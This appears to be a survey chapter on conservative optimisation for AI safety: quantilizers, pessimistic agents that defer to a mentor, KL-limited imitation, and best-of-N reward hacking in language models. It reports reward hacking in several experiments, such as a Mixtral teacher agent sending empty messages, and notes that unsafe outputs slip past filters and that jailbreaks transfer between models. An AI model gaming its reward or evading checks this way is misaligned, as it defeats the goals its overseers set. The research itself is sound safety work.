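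The formula for the guarantee, expected score minus k/q, also helps with choosing q. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) works through the two extremes. If all the actions have similar scores, imitation is best, because departing from the base policy adds risk for little gain. If the base policy has no hidden cost, the agent can safely take the best-scoring action that the base policy ever takes. Between these extremes, lowering q is worthwhile only while the expected score rises faster than the possible cost, k/q.

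### Several choices in a row

The limit of 1/q applies to a single choice. Over a sequence of T separately quantilized choices, the limit is (1/q)ᵀ. Suppose a disaster requires three particular moves in a row, and the base policy makes each with a probability of 1 in 100, so it causes the disaster once in a million attempts. If the agent quantilizes each move separately with q at 0.1, the chance of each move can rise to 1 in 10 and the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000. With q at 0.01, all three moves can become certain, which makes the disaster certain too.

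Risk grows more slowly when the choices are independent. If each of a thousand choices has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 10%. Under the base policy, where each choice has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, it is about 0.1%.

The agent can avoid the compounding by ranking whole plans and quantilizing once. The limit for the whole plan is then 1/q, but the agent gains much less. For example, sampling from the best 1% of a driver's complete journeys gives one of that driver's better journeys, while sampling from the best 1% at every junction could produce a route the driver would almost never take. That route might be better or worse than the driver's usual ones.

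A compromise is to limit how much more often the agent visits each state over the whole task than the trusted policy would. A computer can find the best policy of this kind efficiently if the task is finite and its rules are known. The guarantee then assumes that the hidden cost depends only on which states the agent visits, not on the order of its moves.

### Taking the best of N samples

An exact quantilizer needs to know where the top fraction of the base policy's actions begins. A practical version draws M samples from the base policy, scores them, and picks at random from the m best. Each sample has at most a 1/m chance of being the one picked, and action a appears M × D(a) times on average, so:

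chance of choosing a ≤ (M/m) × D(a)

Picking at random from the best 10 of 1,000 trusted samples makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The same limit applies to taking the single best of 100 samples, and to a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In general, the quantilizer's bound holds for the best of N samples with N in place of 1/q, so the expected value of any non-negative hidden harm rises at most N-fold.

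The best of 100 samples falls outside the base policy's top 1% about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), while an exact quantilizer with q = 0.01 always samples from that top 1%. For the same limit on hidden harm, the quantilizer's average score is at least as high as that of best-of-100 sampling.

Users can change q or N without retraining, so both rules add caution at deployment. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this theory appeared, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for quantilizing over long plans, but taking the best of N samples is easy to build.

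### A tile with a false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested a related agent whose rewards were sometimes wrong. One of its examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

Their experiment used a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true value of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and every empty tile was worth 0.1. The agent could stay on a tile and collect its reward again at every step.

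The quantilising agent wanders until it has visited every tile. It then chooses at random among the tiles whose displayed reward is above a threshold, goes to that tile and stays there. It has no human base policy and in effect treats every tile as equally trustworthy. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps, with the standard deviation for the quantilising agents.

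| | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile, where it observed an average reward of about 0.92 but received almost no true reward. The quantilising agents observed similar rewards but usually received far more true reward. Their results varied widely because the true reward in each run was either high or close to zero, depending on which tile the agent picked.

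With one goal tile, all three thresholds leave the same two candidates, the goal and the corrupt tile, so choosing between them with equal probability would average 0.45 at every threshold. The actual average fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as the threshold rose, so the agent in those runs must have differed from its description in some way. With two and four goal tiles, choosing with equal probability would average 0.60 and 0.72, close to what the agents earned.

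Softmax Q-learning also chooses at random, favouring actions with higher values, but it spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. Everitt and colleagues explain that randomness helps only if it is spread over different sources of reward. If a hundred actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, a random choice will probably end in the corrupt one. Sampling among whole policies can fail in the same way, because many high-scoring policies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. They define a more general agent that avoids this by sampling among policies with separate sources of reward, but describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

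They also proved a guarantee for the simple agent. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average reward per step is at most about 0.06 below the best possible. This assumes that high rewards are common, for example that at least half of the states are worth 0.5 or more. High rewards were much rarer in the experiment's grid, where most tiles were worth 0.1.

The experiment included neither an ensemble nor a robustly trained agent. A lower bound across an ensemble would probably not have helped, because every network would have learned from the same false reward. Adversarial training that altered only the agent's movements would also have left the false reward in place.

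### Imitating the best demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers with a human base policy. In three simulated tasks, the agent's score differed from the true goal, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent exploited the difference.

| Task | Score given to the agent | True goal | What the ordinary agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | distance to the right | reach the finish line quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
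| Hopper | average forward lean | stay up and move forward | leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | points in the game | points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey built the quantilizers by ranking human demonstrations on the given score and training a network to imitate only the highest-scoring fraction q. The caution in this version comes from the choice of training data, so changing q requires retraining.

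The quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than the ordinary agent in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, while those with a larger q did about as well as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

This pattern doesn't match the theory. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because the omitted part of its goal was purely a penalty. Small samples may be part of the reason, since a tenth of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only 38 games. Carey also notes that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them. The results support staying close to human behaviour much more than they support choosing the highest-scoring part of it.

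Neither experiment compared quantilizing with robust training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists quantilizers among several ways to make agents optimise less strongly and still calls for more experiments on how much these methods reduce performance.

### Objections to quantilizing

The guarantee limits hidden cost only to a multiple of the base policy's, so it is weak if the base policy's hidden cost is already high. A discussion under *When to use quantilization* uses the example of hiring a teacher at random from those whose pupils get the best test scores. This works if only a few teachers get their results by drilling pupils for the test. If they all exploit the test as far as they can, nothing limits the gap between scores and real learning, and sampling from the top doesn't help. The reply is that demonstrators usually avoid the worst mistakes even when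 they forget to mention them in the instructions. This is plausible for a driver who never thinks to write "don't drive into the river", but less so for people who are rewarded according to the faulty score.

Hidden benefits can also undermine a quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose half of the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The base policy's average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer with q at 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only when hidden benefits have a limit, and a high limit makes the guarantee weak. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, imitation is the only policy with any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the sizes of the losses.

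Another objection is that the method gives up too much performance. A quantilizer can do only what its base policy might do. If people would complete a task once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer needs a q so small that the guarantee is almost meaningless. Where the score is accurate, the agent also passes up the best action for no benefit. The loss can be small, though. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent got about 20% more points by circling in a lagoon than by winning the race. They estimate that giving up that 20% would let a quantilizer choose from a large range of winning policies.

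Theory offers some support for accepting that kind of loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a capable enough agent maximising an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward's description contains an astronomical amount of information. The agent can instead improve on the present situation if its capabilities are sufficiently limited, though designers still have to find the right limit.

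The right value of q depends on how the score differs from the true goal, as the example with outputs A, B and C showed. If q is too large, the agent keeps too many mediocre actions, and if q is too small, it keeps only actions with inflated scores. Sometimes every high-scoring action is harmful, and then no value of q makes quantilizing better than imitation. In that example, cutting off the top of the ranking would have removed C and raised the average quality, but this requires knowing that the errors are concentrated there, and the standard quantilizer makes no assumption about where they are.

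Another worry is that a non-maximising agent might build or hire one that maximises. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base policy almost never does. This protection weakens as it becomes normal for people to hand tasks to powerful optimisers.

### On an unfamiliar road

A quantilizer can protect against the error on the snowy road, where the ensemble failed because all three networks overrated keeping speed. Suppose a careful driver would keep speed on a snowy bend only once in a thousand times. A quantilizer that uses this driver as its base policy and sets q at 0.1 keeps speed at most once in a hundred times, however high the networks' estimates are. This protection doesn't require anyone to include snow in a simulator or an uncertainty set, which robust training would require.

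The guarantee is useful only if the base policy still drives safely in the snow. Suppose the base policy is a record of how people drive on dry roads, and driving that way on snow leads to a crash on one bend in a hundred. With q at 0.01, the bound on the chance of a crash is 100 times 1%, or 100%, so it rules nothing out. The bound is still correct, but the one-in-a-million risk that the designers measured on dry roads no longer applies. A network trained to imitate a person's driving might not notice the snow and slow down as that person would.

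## An idealised pessimist that defers to a mentor

A quantilizer that learned its base policy on dry roads has no useful guarantee on snow. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent whose guarantee extends to dangers that nobody has met before. The agent is a mathematical ideal, supported by theorems rather than experiments. It counts as deployment-time pessimism because it plans for a worst case every time it acts, and its designers can change how cautious it is without retraining. The paper doesn't compare it with robust training.

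### The worst of the plausible worlds

The agent starts with a large collection of world models. Each one is a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from actions, and its predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far. Each also has a weight, which is the agent's degree of belief that the model is true. The agent can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a person or a trusted policy, and it keeps a second weighted collection of models of how the mentor behaves. At every step, it does the following:

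1. Multiply each world model's weight by the probability the model gave to the latest observation and reward, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Rank the models by weight and keep them from the top until their total weight exceeds β.
3. Score every plan by its expected future reward under whichever kept model is worst for it, and find the plan with the best score.
4. Either hand the decision to the mentor or take the first action of that plan.

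Suppose the car has two models, one with a weight of 0.90 in which snow grips like a dry road, and one with a weight of 0.08 in which snow is slippery. Maintaining speed is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while slowing down is worth 0.6 and 0.5. With β at 0.8, the car keeps only the first model and maintains its speed. With β at 0.95, it keeps both and slows down, because the worst-case value of slowing down is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for maintaining speed.

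More driving on dry roads doesn't change the ratio between these two weights, because both models make the same predictions there. The car therefore doesn't become less cautious about snow.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own plan's score by more than a random margin. If the mentor would earn 0.9 and the plan scores 0.5, a margin drawn evenly between 0 and 2 gives a 20% chance of deferring. A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so it needs this rule to learn about better options from the mentor. The agent also defers whenever every plan scores zero.

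### Two guarantees

Both of the paper's main results assume that the true world is among the agent's models. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so a reward of zero exists only in the agent's hypotheses.

The first result is about performance. If the mentor's true policy is among the mentor models, then with probability 1:

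the lower limit, as time goes on, of (value of the agent's own policy − value of the mentor's policy) ≥ 0

The agent therefore ends up doing at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. It also compares the two policies from the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this kind of guarantee counts an agent as successful even after it has ruined everything, since no policy could do better from there.

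The second result is about avoiding such mistakes. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the next action, within set limits on time and memory. The collection must contain every world model that runs within similar limits. Then:

chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / w

Here w is the starting weight of a particular model constructed in the proof. Designers can make this chance as small as they like by moving β towards 1, without having to describe E or define what makes an event bad.

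The proof uses a copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence before E can therefore lower the copy's weight relative to the true model's. The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far, since the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the copy probably stays among the kept models, and any plan that causes E at the next step scores zero. The agent then chooses a plan with a positive score or, if there isn't one, defers to the mentor.

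The agent is also wary of harmless novelties, because the copy's prediction of disaster doesn't have to be correct. It would hesitate before first crossing a new bridge as well as before first crossing a frozen lake. Cohen and Hutter summarise this behaviour as "pessimists respect precedent". If the mentor drives over the bridge and the agent then receives any reward, that evidence rules out the copy in which crossing is fatal.

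β may need to be very close to 1. If the copy starts with a weight of one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to keep the chance of causing E below 1%, and a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at first, which should raise the weight of the true model and of its copies.

The agent is cautious, but it doesn't just imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and choosing heads earns 1 while choosing tails earns 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it does better than the mentor. The same example shows a gap in the safety guarantee, which covers only the last action before an event. The agent's earlier actions can make the event much more likely. An observer watching the choices will eventually become 99% sure that the coin is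 biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. With β near 1, the agent probably won't make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, but the mentor can.

### Too many models and too many futures

The safety proof requires a collection of models rich enough to contain a copy of the world for every event of concern, which makes the agent impossible to run. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent. It runs each candidate model over the whole history to find the model's weight, then examines every possible future up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimating values to within 0.01 means looking 459 steps ahead. With just two actions and four possible results of each, there are more than 10^414 such futures. In the widest class they discuss, which contains every world model that a program can approximate, no program can calculate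 the weights exactly.

An ensemble is the obvious substitute for this vast collection of models, but it has only a few networks, all trained on the same data in much the same way. The ideal agent keeps the slippery-snow model because nothing on a dry road contradicts it, while an ensemble includes that model only if one of its networks happens to predict that snow is slippery. The theorem is the strongest reason in this literature to expect pessimism to protect against unforeseen dangers, but that protection comes from the breadth of the collection, which an ensemble lacks.

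### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models usually restrain reinforcement learning in another way. They first train a network to imitate human text, then use it as the base policy and penalise the agent for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a and D(a) is the base policy's, then:

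KL(P‖D) = the sum over a of P(a) × log(P(a) / D(a))

Divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural. If an agent always takes an action that the base policy takes once in 1,000 times, its divergence from the base policy is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes that action, the divergence is infinite. The divergences add up over a sequence of actions.

A small divergence from a trusted person would be reassuring, but the base policy is only a learned imitation of that person. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this difference matters in novel situations. Suppose a careful driver always slows down on snow, but the imitator has seen that driver only on dry roads. The imitator gives 95% weight to a model in which the driver slows down on snow and 5% to one in which the driver keeps speed. If an agent keeps its speed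 at the first snowy bend, its divergence from the imitator is log 20, or about 3 nats. The imitator then treats that action as evidence about the driver, drops the first model and predicts that the car will keep its speed at every later bend. The agent can therefore keep its speed for the whole snowy journey with a total divergence from the imitator of about 3 nats, although its divergence from the real driver is infinite.

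Their main theorem generalises this to an ideal imitator that considers every program as a possible model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the agent's reward. Both programs fit past data equally well, so the imitator has to give the longer one some weight. Once the event occurs, the agent can follow a nearly reward-maximising policy for a one-off penalty of roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target score.

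This penalty does not depend on the amount of training data or on how long the agent keeps acting. With more data, some easily described events stop being unprecedented, but new ones keep occurring, such as the millionth step. A developer who relies on the penalty to prevent extreme behaviour can therefore loosen it only extremely slowly as the data grows.

Both proofs use a hypothetical model that matches the truth until something new happens. Such a model makes Cohen and Hutter's agent cautious because the agent takes the worst case over its models. An ordinary imitator averages over its models instead, so the hypothetical model allows misbehaviour.

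Total variation, another measure of distance, would be worse. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that when developers limit this distance, only the actions that maximise the agent's reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation and also served as the base policy. The agent wrote the teacher's side and received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive another model rated it. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

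A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a lucrative strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a larger penalty stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore gave the agent a limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5 each. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same strategy but sustained it less reliably.

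The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first teacher won.

| | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think that far fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the agent's behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the model that imitated them. Their guess is reasonable, but they had no way to measure it.

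When the conversation was twice as long but the total budget stayed the same, the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a complete change of behaviour over a long task.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't test the theorem's central case, in which the agent waits for an unprecedented event. The researchers also note that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earns reward, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that reward-maximising policies are simple.

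### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a different base policy, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps each model of the person it imitates that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help.

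In the snow example, the driver never keeps speed under one model and never slows down under the other. If α is below 0.05, the imitator keeps both models, so each action gets a probability of zero and the imitator always asks the driver. When the driver slows down, that refutes the second model, and from then on the imitator slows down on snow without asking.

If the true model of the person starts with weight w, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Lowering the imitator's probabilities raises an agent's KL divergence from it, so any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. An agent with any finite limit on this divergence can therefore never do something the person would never do, even in a situation nobody foresaw.

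In return, the agent must be able to stop and ask the mentor for help, because there may be no policy close enough to the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of asking shrinks over time. In their simulation, an imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million possible models of the employee it was imitating. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. It asked on about 4% of the steps where a client needed a recommendation, and no client ever quit.

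The proven limit on asking is much looser. It caps the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities. In this example, the cap is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight. The simulation also guaranteed that the true model was among the candidates, an assumption that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe as infeasible in many real settings. They have no general advice on choosing α, which depends on the unknown w.

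Nobody has tested an agent with this imitator as its base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say finding a practical approximation is an open problem. They suggest an ensemble as a possible step, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe could happen unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

### The price of asking

The number of questions was the main dispute in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about the pessimistic imitator. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case in which the wrong models behave well almost all the time. If they take turns making wrong predictions, each question may eliminate only one of them. Christiano thought describing the right model could take 100 bits more than describing a harmful one, in which case the number of questions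 might grow to around 2^100. Cohen replied that one observation would usually eliminate a large share of the models. He also expected the harmful models to be longer, since they have to encode both how to predict the person correctly and when to stop doing so. Neither side had a proof, and the practical value of the guarantee depends heavily on who is right.

Christiano also asked whether it is always safe to wait for help. If many systems use the same method, they may all stop at the same time, as a fleet of cars might in the first snow of the year, and one mentor can't take over thousands of cars.

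Later work replaces the assumption about the true model with other assumptions. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that follows its ordinary policy in familiar situations and asks a mentor when the current situation is too far from those where the mentor has recommended the action it would otherwise take. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both go to zero. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same place and follows its own path, so an agent that ruins everything early doesn't count as successful.

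The proof doesn't need weights over world models, but it assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity. A car that measures a snowy bend as similar to a dry one won't ask the mentor. The number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation, so it rises steeply with n. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one feature and more than 500,000 with ten.

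An agent without a mentor can abstain instead. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) proves that such an agent can learn while avoiding irreparable errors, but only if some of its inputs are close to what it already knows. Otherwise, it has no safe way to find out what works.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) bounds the chance that an action causes harm by taking the worst case, which is the highest chance under any theory that remains plausible. The bound again requires the true theory to be among the candidates.

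A method that can already run is consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) introduced in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It combines k generative models, of which the user assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. The procedure draws an output from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with this probability:

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the output) / (average of all k probabilities)

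If three models assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.5 to an output and s is 2, the chance of accepting it is about 0.6%. An output to which all three assign the same probability is always accepted. If no output is accepted in R attempts, the system abstains. Like the pessimistic imitator, this rule discounts whatever only one model would do, and it requires no retraining.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", so the guarantee covers unforeseen kinds of harm, but it is weak if the models share a fault. For example, some prompts that defeat one language model's safety training also work on many others. The models must also overlap enough to agree on an output. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the system abstains 37% of the time even after 100 attempts,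 and the bound on risk is then 100 times the safest models' average. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even harmless language models had very little overlap.

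## Language models choosing answers by an imperfect score

Consensus sampling works only if several language models tend to give the same answers. Developers more often use a single language model with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it would be if the system drew only one.

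The reward model's score is an imperfect measure of quality, so choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers that the model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the scores of a model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the lower 95% of answers, true quality equals the score. The top 5% are worthless answers that score highly because of a flaw in the reward model.

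| N | Average score | Chance of a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

As N grows, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at N = 4 and then falls sharply. Khalaf and colleagues proved that the expected true quality of best-of-N changes direction at most once as N increases.

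Real models show the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that a small Llama model using best-of-N solved up to 79.3% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 71.5% at N = 512.

### Choosing how many answers to draw

The curve has at most one peak, so a developer can look for the peak and stop there, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both reward-model and true-quality scores. The true-quality scores might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every answer. HedgeTune then calculates the N at which drawing more answers stops helping, which is 4 in the example.

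It can also tune two variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws a fixed number of answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(t × score). At t = 0 the pick is random, and a very large t gives ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers each time and returns the highest-scoring one. Its choices closely match those of a language model trained to maximise the score under a KL penalty, so a developer can try different penalty strengths without training a new model for each.

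Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after reversing the relationship between score and quality at the top of the ranking. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 draws onwards. They also trained small reward models on preference data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these reward models were misleading at every N, and in those cases it was best to ignore the score.

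Hedging adds caution at deployment, but it doesn't adjust to unfamiliar prompts. The best N depends on how often the reward model is wrong, which the developer measures in advance. If new prompts made the top 20% of answers worthless instead of the top 5%, best-of-4 in the example would average 0.26, worse than the 0.32 from a single answer.

### Limiting how far selection can go

In best-of-N, a larger N gives the system more good answers to find and also makes it rely more heavily on the score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate these effects with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, that controls the degree of caution, and it gives each answer a weight:

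weight = max(0, (score − cut-off) / β)

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and find the cut-off that makes their average weight equal to 1.
2. Draw another N answers and consider them one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − cut-off) / (highest possible score − cut-off), or zero if its score is below the cut-off.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more answer from the language model without checking its score.

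In the example, a β of 0.125 puts the cut-off at 0.5. The algorithm rejects the lower half of the answers and accepts an answer with a score of 0.75 half the time. No answer becomes more than about four times as likely as before, which is also the limit for best-of-4. The average true quality is about 0.65 for any large N.

This rule maximises the expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the language model's ordinary behaviour. That divergence grows with the square of the increase in an answer's probability, so the penalty is large when the algorithm concentrates on a few rare answers. The algorithm applies pessimism by penalising departures from ordinary behaviour, without estimating the uncertainty of individual scores.

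The theory compares the algorithm with any better policy that a developer might hope to match. It depends on how well the language model already covers that policy's answers:

C = the average, over the better policy's answers, of (better policy's probability / language model's probability)

If the language model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and the better policy gives only those answers in the same proportions, C is 100. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's own answers. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall in quality smaller than about ε√C. InferenceTimePessimism achieves this with the right β, up to a constant factor. Best-of-N, even with an ideal N, can only guarantee a shortfall of roughly the cube root of Cε². With C at 100 and ε at 0.01, the two shortfalls are about 0.10 and 0.22, ignoring constants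 and logarithms.

The proof shows that the average scoring error under any selection rule is at most about ε times the square root of that rule's C. The chi-squared penalty keeps C small, which limits how much errors in the score can affect the selection. Once N is large enough, the accepted answers closely follow the intended distribution, and drawing more answers doesn't change that distribution. Answer quality therefore has a lower bound that holds however large N becomes, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality can still fall towards this bound if it starts above it.

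The floor also depends on ε, which can vary by prompt. On a prompt unlike the reward model's training data, ε may be large and the floor low, and β doesn't adjust automatically.

The experiments used three sets of maths and science questions and four reward models. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 draws lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each test but kept N at 8,192.

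### Average quality or head-to-head wins

Whether best-of-N needs replacing depends partly on the measure of success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a method by its win rate, or how often its answer is better than an ordinary one from the same language model. They argue that this is closer to how developers train and test reward models, since people usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one.

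Measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is provably as good as any selection method, up to a logarithmic factor, while InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. This is compatible with the analysis based on average quality, because a rare answer of exceptional quality can raise the average a lot but counts as only one win. For the same reason, win rate is a poor measure of safety, since a method that is slightly better 99 times and disastrous once has a win rate of 99%.

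Best-of-N still leads to reward hacking under this measure when N is too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which picks at random from the top 1/M of the N answers. The possible loss from reward hacking then grows with M × e instead of N × e, where e is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. The developer can therefore draw as many answers as the budget allows, but still has to choose M.

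With M = 4, this method averages 0.68 in the example, compared with 0.65 for InferenceTimePessimism and 0.62 for best-of-4. All three return a worthless answer 19% to 20% of the time, but this method scores higher because it never returns an answer from the bottom three quarters of the ranking.

### A filter that passes some unsafe answers

Many systems add a safety filter, which rejects answers that a safety model classifies as harmful before the reward model ranks the rest. If no answer passes, the system can fall back on refusing to respond. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that filtering and then ranking answers can make the filter's rare mistakes common in the final output.

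In the simplest simulation, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass anyway, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The reward model's errors are five times as large for the unsafe answers that pass as for the safe ones, so the highest scores tend to belong to unsafe answers. About 2% of the returned answers were unsafe with one draw, rising to almost all of them with 8,192 draws.

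The filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the whole system's safety. If 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every possible safe answer, the chance of returning one of them is 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500.

Wachi and colleagues also tested real models on 714 harmful requests, drawing up to 256 answers for each and using a separate classifier to judge safety. As the number of draws rose from one to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with a reward model called Beaver, but fell to 6.8% with another called Skywork. The answers and the filter were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers. With 256 draws, an unsafe answer outscored every safe one 11.7% of the time under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. In another 1.6% of cases under each model, only unsafe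 answers had passed the filter.

A version of InferenceTimePessimism that works on the filtered answers limits this effect. If a share κ of the answers that pass are unsafe, and C measures how far selection departs from a random choice among them, then:

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

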